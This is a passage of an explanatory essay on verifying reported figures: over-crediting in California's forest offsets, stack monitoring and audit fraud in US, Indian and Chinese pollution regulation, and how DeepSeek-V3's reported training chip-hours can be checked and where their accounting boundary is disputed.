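They estimate that CARB issued 30.0 million credits too many, or 29.4% of those analysed, worth about $410 million. The 90% confidence intervals are 20.5 to 38.6 million credits, 20.1% to 37.8%, and $280 million to $528 million. These intervals account for sampling error in the survey plots, but not for the chance that species is the wrong basis for comparison.

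Results vary widely between projects. One Southern Cascades project consisted mostly of tanoak and Douglas fir, which store far more carbon per acre than the ponderosa pine included in its regional average. About half of its credits were excess. In New Mexico, the rules let a project consisting largely of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which common practice was then zero. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits, and Badgley and colleagues found that none were justified. Those credits equal about 15% of the net excess for the whole programme.

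Some projects appeared under-credited, including three on the northern California coast. Tanoak is common in these forests, partly because loggers had taken the more valuable redwood and Douglas fir. The classifier therefore compared them with tanoak forests, which hold less carbon in that area than the regional average. Badgley and colleagues concede that this probably overstates the under-crediting, because the conifers may grow back.

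The estimate corrects only the average and keeps the protocol's central assumption that, without credits, every owner would have logged down to it. If some owners would never have logged at all, the true excess is larger.

### CARB's reply

The regulator, CARB, called the study a "comparison against an alternative method" and not an evaluation of the programme in *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021). This objection is partly right. Badgley and colleagues write that their estimate doesn't depend on counterfactual analysis, but they replaced one reference forest with another, and the 30 million figure is only as good as the replacement. Still, it is hard to justify comparing a tanoak forest near the coast with dry ponderosa pine when tanoak plots are available.

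CARB's more specific objections vary in quality. One is that the new averages rest on fewer plots, with unknown uncertainty. But the study's final range accounts for the variance of those plots, whereas CARB's own common practice values are single numbers with no range. In one Alaskan area, more than 9.5 million upfront credits rest on data from 79 plots.

CARB also said that the study left out the legal and financial limits on logging that constrain real baselines. But such limits can only raise a baseline, which reduces credits, so omitting them should, if anything, make the estimate of over-crediting too low. The objection that the study didn't account for differences in land productivity seems fairer, since the same species stores more carbon on good soil. That could change the results for individual projects in either direction.

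*The importance of additionality and accurate baselines for carbon credit integrity* (2023), by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), supports the main finding with a different method. EDF, an American group that wants to improve the offset market and keep it, studied one ecologically varied region and adjusted for species and growing conditions. Several credited projects there did not hold significantly more carbon than typical private management would have produced.

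CARB wrote to ProPublica, a news organisation that had reported on the study, that there was no proof of "cheating". ProPublica pointed out in *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* that its reporters had never used the word and had said that the rules allowed these practices. On the evidence so far, owners were making a choice the rules permitted, and a very simple one, because an owner could benefit by enrolling a forest without knowing that the average was off.

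### Whether owners cut fewer trees

If credits prevented logging, harvests should have fallen on enrolled land compared with similar land outside the programme. Coffield and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, looked for such a drop in satellite records of California's 37 projects. For the 16 that began by 2014, they could compare several years before and after enrolment.

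They found no general fall in harvesting and no general increase in the rate at which the forests gained carbon. The baselines also fit poorly with the longer history. Between 1986 and 2012, before the programme began, the carbon in coastal forests grew by about 1% a year, both on land that would later enrol and on the private land around it. The typical baseline assumes that an owner would have reversed this growth and cut the forest down to the regional average.

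The two big timber companies in the study seem to have enrolled different kinds of land. At Green Diamond, only 4% of the carbon on project land was in redwood, the most valuable timber, compared with 25% on the rest of its property. Sierra Pacific's active and proposed project land had been harvested 27% more than its other land, so these forests may have been about to regrow anyway. A company can earn credits on either kind of land without changing its plans.

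The satellite carbon maps end in 2017, and the harvest maps show where logging occurred but not how heavy it was. The carbon maps show no consistent bias in the projects' reported carbon stocks, but the reported growth was 2.4 times as fast as the maps suggest. Owners need new field measurements only every 12 years and estimate the years between with growth models, which leave out effects such as drought. The satellites may also miss some growth in very dense forest. Upfront credits depend on the initial stock, so the gap in growth rates mostly affects later credits.

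*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* describes a study by Stapp and colleagues that also found no significant sign of additionality in the first five years of 90 projects across the United States. *Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality* (Pinto, 2023) reports that CARB saw potential biases in that study too. The study also covers only five years of a 100-year commitment, and a finding of no significant effect doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

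Song, Aldy and colleagues (2025), in *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects*, used field measurements instead of satellite data. They used the exact locations of Forest Service plots in 20 northern states to match plots to 34 projects in California's market. Before enrolment, the project forests had on average been gaining carbon compared with similar plots elsewhere. When the researchers simulated owners' choices, they could reproduce the enrolment pattern only by assuming baselines with about twice the observed harvesting. They conclude that the projects in California's market were not additional.

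### Revising the rules

CARB said in 2021 that it expected to update the protocol after its 2022 climate plan. In August 2026, Mason (2026) told a webinar that the protocols had still not had a science update in a decade. A state law now requires CARB to report to the legislature on offsets by the end of 2026 and to update every offset protocol by 1 January 2029 (CARB, *Senate Bill 840*, 2025).

Washington State, which had copied California's protocol, was the first to revise it. Washington Department of Ecology's *Adopted revisions to Ecology's US Forest Offset protocol* (2026) describes separate averages for each forest type within an ecological region. In the lowlands around Puget Sound, for example, the average is 148 tonnes per acre for alder and maple but 245 for hemlock and Sitka spruce. When a forest starts above common practice, its baseline can be at most 20% below its initial stock.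 The state generally spreads the opening credits over ten years, recalculates the baseline at the end of that period, and assumes twice as much leakage as before.

The 20% limit would have made no difference to the western forest in the example above, because its baseline was only 19% below its stock. The finer averages should do more, but there is a limit to how fine they can be, because each division leaves fewer survey plots in a group. Even a single forest type grows better in some valleys than in others.

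Song and colleagues predict that stricter, realistic baselines would solve the over-crediting but also drive many forest owners out of the market, including some who would have stored more carbon.

Washington now requires participating owners to enrol all their forest within the same small watershed, mainly to stop them from moving their logging to nearby land. The rule also limits their choice of which stands to include, but the state cannot make the owners of ordinary forest enrol. A common average avoids disputes over each project's baseline, but the owners who gain most will still be those whose forest holds more carbon than the average for reasons unrelated to the credits.

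## Metered pollution: when physical readings were trusted and when they were faked

One way to avoid the baseline problem in offsets is to charge polluters for what they emit, rather than estimate what they would have emitted. This works well for a power plant's sulfur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, because the gas leaves through a smokestack where instruments can measure it. American power plants have had to account for their measured sulfur dioxide emissions since 1995, and their figures seem to be accurate. Pollution from factories in India and power plants in China could also be measured with the right equipment, but many of their figures were false.

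### Charging for each ton that leaves the stack

The Acid Rain Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs, limits the total sulfur dioxide from power plants. EPA issues allowances, each good for one ton, and after the end of the year every plant must hold as many allowances as it emitted tons. A plant with allowances to spare can sell them, so its operator would like to report a low number. But nobody has to estimate what the plant would have emitted without the programme. For any hour, the sum is

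emissions = concentration of sulfur dioxide in the stack gas × volume of gas

and continuous monitors in the stack measure both terms. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) covers a related programme with the same monitoring rules. In 2023, every coal-fired unit in it had such monitors, and they captured 99% of the programme's sulfur dioxide.

The plants run the monitors themselves, so EPA needed rules that would make honest readings the cheapest option. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006), by EPA staff members Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, describes these rules. Twice a year, testers measure the stack gas themselves and compare their readings with the monitor's. If the two agree to within 7.5%, the plant needs only one test a year. By 2006, the average discrepancy was about 2.5% or less. Even in the first 18 months, monitors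 passed 98.1% of these tests, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data*.

A monitor can pass its accuracy test and still read slightly low every time, which over a year would save its owner many allowances. A statistical check for bias therefore also compares the monitor's readings with the testers'. If the monitor reads low, the plant must scale up the emissions it reports. A plant whose monitor reads high gets no reduction until it fixes the instrument.

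EPA also compares different records from the same plant. A unit that burns more fuel should generate more electricity, and if the records don't fit that pattern, EPA's software can flag the plant for a field audit. The agency doesn't share this software with the plants. Some of its field auditors test the monitors with their own equipment.

### Making gaps expensive

Every monitor breaks down sometimes, and an operator might cause a breakdown when emissions are high. Say a plant's scrubber removes most of the sulfur dioxide before it reaches the stack, so the plant normally emits 1 ton an hour. The scrubber fails for 200 hours, and emissions rise to 5 tons an hour. With the monitor running, the plant needs 1,000 allowances for that period. If it could switch the monitor off and fill the gap with the average of the hours before and after, it would need only 200.

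The rules allow that average when gaps are short and rare. As gaps grow longer or more frequent, the plant must use higher substitute values, and eventually it may have to report the maximum the stack could produce. If the maximum here is 6 tons an hour, switching off the monitor would raise the number of allowances the plant owes from 1,000 to 1,200. An operator could still gain from an outage of a few hours, but repeated outages would lower the monitor's record of availability and raise the substitute values for later gaps.

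EPA (2021) found that plants had measured 99.4% of the data for 181 million operating hours from 3,963 units between 2015 and 2019. The other 1.1 million or so hours had substitute values, and in roughly 42% of those, the plant had to use a method that EPA considers highly likely to overstate emissions. Gaps were too rare to hide much pollution, but the figures can't show how much of that is due to the substitution rule, because reliable instruments would also produce few gaps.

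A plant without enough allowances pays a fixed penalty for each missing ton, and EPA does not have to go to court to collect it. In 2004, four units out of 3,391 were short by a total of 465 tons. The missing allowances would have cost $139,500, but the owners paid about $1.4 million in penalties and also had to make up the tons the following year. The penalty rises with inflation, and EPA (2025) set it at $5,053 a ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026.

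A plant complies if its allowances cover the emissions it reports. Schakenbach and colleagues put compliance above 99% and count nine enforcement cases over monitoring in ten years, and EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows that every facility in the programme held enough allowances in 2022. The compliance rate is weaker evidence of honest readings than it looks, because it would also have been 100% if every plant had faked its readings.

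The accuracy tests are better evidence, although the plants submit the results to EPA. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* says that reported accuracy between 2017 and 2021 was better than the rules required and either steady or improving. Operators also report increases in emissions. E&E News found from EPA's data that sulfur dioxide from coal-fired plants rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025 (*Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). Plants that routinely made up their figures would have had little reason to report an 18% rise, though this doesn't rule out some under-reporting.

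### Gujarat: auditors who worked for the plants

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly until an experiment changed the arrangement for some plants. Forest projects usually choose and pay the verifiers of their carbon claims in the same way.

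Under the rules, an auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But audit fees were suspiciously low. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for the textile plants that made up most of the sample, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Some people in the industry said a report could be bought for 10,000. Auditors who charged that little can hardly have been taking all the samples.

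Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of them, at random, under new rules and left the rest as they were. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
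- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare what auditors had reported with what the colleges found at the same outlet. In the table, the first row covers all pollutants and comes from the study's regression estimates. The second covers only particles in boiler smoke and gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

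| Share of readings | Plant-paid auditors | Repeat readings | Assigned auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (particles) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the limit. Auditors who invented a number mostly chose one slightly below the limit (second row), presumably because it would pass without attracting attention. Actual pollution levels varied much more. Some plants were so clean that their auditors had overstated their pollution, probably because a default figure was cheaper than a measurement.

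The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, since assigned auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

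About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Plants had reason to worry about honest reports because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show whether independent payment would have been enough without the repeat readings. The bonus for accuracy may have mattered, because when it began, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the others. But this was a change over time, not a randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depended on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe a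 well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor looking for repeat business would still want a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring.

### China: comparing smokestack monitors with a satellite

Automatic monitors eliminate the auditor who could write down a convenient number, but the plant still controls the instrument. From the end of 2013, China required more than 14,000 firms to upload hourly smokestack readings to public websites. In July 2014, the sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones, such as the region around Beijing.

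Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the plants' readings against sulfur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not alter. Because the satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide in a column of air, the researchers needed plants without much other industry nearby. From 256 plants in four provinces, they kept 35 for the comparison, each of which accounted for at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 km.

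The table shows how much each measure changed after the deadline, in log points. Log points are close to percentages when the change is small, but a fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

| Area | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Smokestack monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less strict | 200 | −33 | −21 |
| Strictest | 50 | −51 | 0 |

In the less strict areas, the satellite and the monitors broadly agreed, and they agreed almost exactly when the researchers kept only the most isolated plants. In the strictest areas, the monitors showed a larger fall, but the satellite showed none. This group had few plants, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But if the satellite readings had matched the monitors as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 33 points.

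Karplus and colleagues call this "suggestive of misreporting", and they have some further evidence. Plants sometimes stopped reporting data, for 19 days on average, and said their pollution controls were not working properly. In the strictest areas, reported compliance improved substantially after these gaps. Under the American rules, an outage that long would probably have been expensive. In China, the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a manager who couldn't meet the limit might reasonably have chosen to falsify the data.

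Manipulation was far from universal. The plants' own monitors showed that nearly half of those in the strictest areas still had not met the new limit by June 2016. The researchers also tested whether nearby factories had started polluting more, since that could have hidden a real improvement from the satellite, but found no sign of it.

Many power plants have several boilers, and not all of the boilers had monitors. The researchers could not rule out another explanation, that plants had moved production to the dirtier, unmonitored boilers. In that case, the total would have been wrong even if every reading on the website was accurate.

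### Coal samples and a default worth avoiding

The satellite comparison suits sulfur dioxide because the gas doesn't last long in the air. It would be much harder to do for carbon dioxide, which builds up for centuries. When China's national carbon market began trading in 2021, covering only power companies, a plant's emissions figure could depend on laboratory tests of its coal. Leaving aside the little carbon that stays in the ash, the calculation is

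carbon dioxide = energy in the coal burned × carbon per unit of energy × 44/12

where 44/12 converts a weight of carbon into a weight of carbon dioxide. The middle term varies with the type of coal, so companies had to submit samples every month. If a company failed to do so, it had to use a default value, and the default was high. S&P Global (2022) reports that some companies falsified samples or reports to avoid it.

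The incentive was large because plants without coal samples had to use a high default carbon content, then about 0.0336 tonnes per gigajoule of energy. Suppose a plant burned coal containing 10 million gigajoules, with a true carbon content of 0.027. It would emit 990,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide but have to report 1,232,000. A laboratory report showing 0.027 would reduce the allowances it needed by 242,000 tonnes.

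Reports of falsified data at the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou emerged in July 2021, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. The environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams that autumn and named four firms in March 2022. China Daily reports that when power companies had not kept coal from 2019 and 2020, Zhongtan Nengtou suggested they submit fake samples. Some clients delivered their coal in batches, but the firm still issued a separate report for each month. S&P Global reports that the firm's consulting contract also included a promise to clients about their emission allowances.

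Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022) reports that the ministry's charges against the four firms included altering test dates and manipulating reports. A correction to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* clarifies that not every charge applied to every firm. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* describes all four as auditing companies and says the data belonged to their clients, which suggests a conflict of interest similar to the one in Gujarat.

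China's default and EPA's substitute values both follow the principle that a company should not gain by failing to measure. The principle seems to have worked in the United States but encouraged fraud in China, probably because companies in the two countries had different options when data were missing. An American operator could avoid the high values by repairing the monitor, and faking the data would have meant inventing a long series of hourly readings that also fitted the plant's fuel and electricity records. A Chinese company that had thrown away its coal from 2019 could no longer sample it, so it could either pay the inflated amount or get a forged test, which only had to contain a plausible number.

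Fake samples may therefore have brought some companies' figures closer to the truth. That doesn't excuse the fraud, since someone inventing a number has no reason to stop at the true one. But the number of forged tests is a poor measure of how far total emissions were understated.

In June 2022 the ministry lowered the default by 8.1%, to 0.03085, and made the reporting procedures more flexible. For the plant in the example, the lower default would reduce the value of a suitable test from 242,000 tonnes to about 141,000. That November the ministry proposed tightening the benchmarks that determine how many allowances coal plants receive. S&P Global's *China tightens emissions benchmarks for coal plants in national carbon market* (2022) attributes the change to better carbon accounting. That explanation makes sense if the high default had overstated coal plants' emissions.

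*Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2026) recommends phasing in measurement and reporting, partly to reduce the risk of giving allowances to the wrong companies. China might have avoided some of the forgery this way, because a year or two of reporting without money at stake would have given power companies time to start keeping samples of their coal.

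### What a second measurement can expose

People in India and China falsified physical readings on a large scale, so a reading is not reliable just because the quantity can be measured. Someone without a stake in the result also has to measure it, or at least be likely to. But the fraud required false records, which can conflict with other evidence. An invented smoke reading differed from what the engineering colleges found at the same outlet, and a set of monthly coal tests was inconsistent with the coal having arrived in one batch.

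Second measurements have limits. Only 35 of the 256 Chinese plants were isolated enough for the satellite to distinguish their emissions. In Gujarat, the colleges usually sampled smoke emitted days after the auditor's sample, so one disagreement proved little, and the fraud became obvious only across hundreds of readings. Coal is even harder to check, because nobody can retest it after it has burned unless the plant kept a sample.

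The Gujarat reform would not fix an inflated baseline. If California applied the whole reform to its forest offsets, the owner in the wet western forest would still receive 287,000 credits, because the first inventory was already correct. The auditor with the most accurate readings would earn a bonus for confirming that inventory.

If plants in China did use unmonitored boilers, their case is the closest to the offset cases, because a plant could have done this without reporting any false numbers. Repeating the readings at the monitored stacks would not have exposed the practice. The satellite could detect it because it measured pollution across the whole area, including from the boilers that the reports left out. A company's compute figure has the same weakness, since every chip-hour in it can be real while other runs are left out.

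## DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours: a checkable number with a disputed boundary

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that roughly matched leading American ones in DeepSeek's own tests. The company also reported a surprisingly small number of chip-hours for the training, which helped set off a sell-off in AI stocks a month later. Outsiders can check this number far better than they can check a forest baseline, and so far it has held up. It is harder to settle how much of DeepSeek's work the number should have included.

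### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the chip-hours among three stages. In pre-training, the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens. A shorter stage let it handle longer text, and post-training trained it to follow instructions and reason better.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
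|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figures are less certain than the hours because they depend on an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used $2 an hour but described the chips as "our cluster", so the cost seems to be a notional rent rather than a bill anyone paid. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume prices between $1.50 and $3.00, at which the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

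DeepSeek also stated that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

### Checking the hours against the model

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

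The chips set an upper limit on this total. An H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the pre-training hours could have supplied at most

2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%, well inside the usual range of 20% to 60%. A result of 80% would have suggested that DeepSeek used more chip-hours or trained on fewer tokens than it reported.

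For comparison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same shortcut. Each chip therefore averaged about 342 trillion FLOP per second, almost the same as in V3's training.

This match is a little surprising, because H800 chips exchange data more slowly than H100s, and mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication between chips. But DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed, and wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating. V3's total is low because the model uses relatively few parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many as V3, and its training took about 11 times as many hours.

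*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate what a model like V3 should need. It predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's total. Its predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's staff, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within 0.1% of the original figure.

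The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because both numbers come from the same company. DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. The total may therefore have been calculated from a rate and a token count rather than by adding up logged hours. If so, it could omit time lost to broken chips and restarts. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model during training, so any such loss was probably small.

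### Why one run has several utilisation figures

The 35% figure depends on which operations are included and how full speed is defined. Zhao and colleagues give two other figures for V3, 38.9% and 43.7%, and both are correct.

They differ in how they count attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. The shortcut leaves it out. During training, V3 predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so only half of the possible comparisons are needed. The lower figure counts only that half, while the higher one counts every comparison. The table applies each way of counting to the 2.664 million pre-training hours.

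| Operations counted | Total (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, without attention | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |
| With all possible comparisons | 4.1 × 10^24 | 44% | 22% |

The last column assumes that the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit one. Neither peak quite fits V3, because DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit but kept attention and some other sensitive steps at higher precision. Analysts also disagree on the 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion FLOP per second for the H800, only about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure, which would raise the 17% to 23%.

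This matters little to a reader who knows the convention behind a utilisation figure, but an analyst who has only the chip-hours must guess the rest, and the choice of peak can double the estimate. Assuming 40% utilisation, the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pre-training and the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10^24.

Recomputation adds another ambiguity. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. A developer can instead discard some and recalculate them when needed, which gives the chips more work without training the model any further.

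DeepSeek repeated only a few steps of the forward pass that take little compute, and it describes the overhead as minor. If it had repeated the entire forward pass, V3 would have needed eight operations per active parameter per token instead of six. The total would have been a third higher, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the chips would have been 46% busy by that count.

For developers that recompute more, the total depends on whether the repeated operations count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that this and similar exclusions create loopholes, and that developers should count all the computing they use. That rule is harder to game, but it would assign different totals to two identical models if one developer had less memory available.

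### How much the checks could miss

The calculation above shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it does not show that they are true. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot count its training tokens or read the chip logs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt the reported figures.

Normal utilisation also varies widely. V3's pre-training would have taken 1.5 million chip-hours at 60% of the 16-bit peak and 4.6 million at 20%, so DeepSeek could have reported any number in between without raising much suspicion.

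Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware with estimates from parameters and tokens for 23 models. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. V3 is a typical case. At the 50% utilisation the European Commission assumed in its worked example, V3's hardware estimate would be 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.4 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. At Epoch AI's default of 30%, it would be 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the estimate from parameters and tokens.

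Because honest estimates differ this much, a regulator cannot treat every gap as a sign of fraud. Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance, but they concede that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, since the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. A developer could halve both its reported token count and its reported chip-hours, and the calculated utilisation would still be 35%.

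They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. V3 would have been an obvious candidate, since it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many tests with about a tenth of the chip-hours. But either a better training method or a false record would trigger this check, so a regulator can use it only to decide where to look.

Power and data-traffic readings from the chips could narrow the uncertainty. A 2026 estimator that used such readings had a median error of 10.4% on a two-chip machine, rising to about 25% when the estimator's designer created workloads to mislead it.

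These errors are still fairly small compared with those in forest baselines, where the highest permitted figure could be more than 14 times the lowest. A rival could also repeat part of DeepSeek's measurement by building a model with V3's architecture, training it on 2,048 H800 chips for an hour and counting the tokens processed. The chips would cost about $4,000 to rent at DeepSeek's price, though the rival would also need equally good software. This would test the claimed speed, but it would not show how many tokens DeepSeek used.

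A loose check is also enough to compare V3's training with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even at full 16-bit speed, all 2.788 million hours would have supplied only 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. To cross it using 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek would have needed to use more than 50% of the chips' 8-bit peak, over twice the highest utilisation in the table. So if the hours are right, V3's own training stayed below the threshold under any of these ways of counting operations, though including other models or experiments could change that.

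### The teacher model

Casper and colleagues object to DeepSeek's boundary because V3 learned partly from another model. During post-training, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to generate worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, then trained V3 on data derived from those solutions. DeepSeek did not include the training of R1, the teacher model, in V3's total.

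When DeepSeek tried the same kind of data from the teacher on an older model, V2.5, that model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a coding test rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. Casper and colleagues call DeepSeek's accounting myopic and argue that V3's actual cost was "much greater" than the reported $6 million. They could not show by how much, because DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1.

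DeepSeek reported R1's training chip-hours in September 2025, in the supplement to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The total was 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. About 101,000 hours went to R1-Zero, a preliminary version, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to creating training data. These figures are also easy to check for consistency. For R1-Zero, 512 chips running for 198 hours comes to just over 101,000 chip-hours.

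Adding all of R1's hours would raise V3's total by only 5%, to about 2.94 million hours and $5.9 million. On these figures, Casper and colleagues were right that DeepSeek had left something out but wrong about how much it mattered.

That conclusion depends on which R1 was the teacher. DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's own pre-trained base model, so V3's total already includes the part of R1's training that used the most compute. But the teacher was an internal model that existed before V3 was finished, and it may have been a different version. If DeepSeek built it on an older base model, counting all the compute used to make the teacher could add much of another large pre-training run. The published R1 total also leaves out the preparatory experiments DeepSeek mentions, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips, because the cost table lists only H800 hours.

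V3 and R1 both depend on the same 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. If each model's total includes them, adding the two totals counts those hours twice. If only V3's total includes them, R1 appears to have taken almost no compute. Either method could be reasonable, but a reader who does not know which one the developer used can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### The research behind the final run

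Experiments probably account for much more of the missing compute than R1 does. DeepSeek's technical report describes some of them. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes in both 8-bit and 16-bit versions, each on about a trillion tokens. The larger model was similar in size to DeepSeek's earlier V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. By the shortcut, one run at that size would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the 8-bit and 16-bit runs together would equal about 8% of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also tested other design choices, including its method of balancing work between experts, which it tried on models of two sizes.

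DeepSeek's account of V3 does not include a total for this research, but Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute spending at three other companies that went to final training runs.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates for 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used each released model's compute, with assumed prices and utilisation, to estimate the cost of the final runs.

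The exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models would lower the share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the research spending would still include work on video. The percentages also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or engineers are deciding what to try next, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

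If DeepSeek's spending followed a similar pattern, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek may have been more frugal than the other three companies. Each company's ratio also covers all the models it released over about a year, so some of the implied research would belong to models other than V3.

Even with perfect logs, it would be hard to say how much of the experimental compute belongs to V3. An experiment on balancing experts might help V3, its successor and several models that DeepSeek never releases. The logs could show how many hours the experiment took, but not how to divide them among those models. One could ask whether V3 would have been worse without the experiment, but that is the kind of counterfactual that makes offset baselines so difficult. A company-wide total avoids this problem,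 but a total for a single model needs a rule for which hours to count, as the EU found when it had to decide how to treat discarded runs.

### How readers misunderstood the figure

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, reducing the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Kahn (2025), in Fortune, attributed the fall to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which seemed to rival the best American models at "a fraction of the cost".

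It is unclear how much of the sell-off came from misreading the $5.6 million. Investors had good reason to notice that V3's training run needed about a tenth of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B's. But it made no sense to compare the cost of V3's final run with an American company's whole research budget. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute is about 900 times $5.6 million. Its final training runs in 2024, which covered several models, cost about $500 million, or about 90 times $5.6 million. Counting all research compute instead of only final runs makes the gap look ten times larger.

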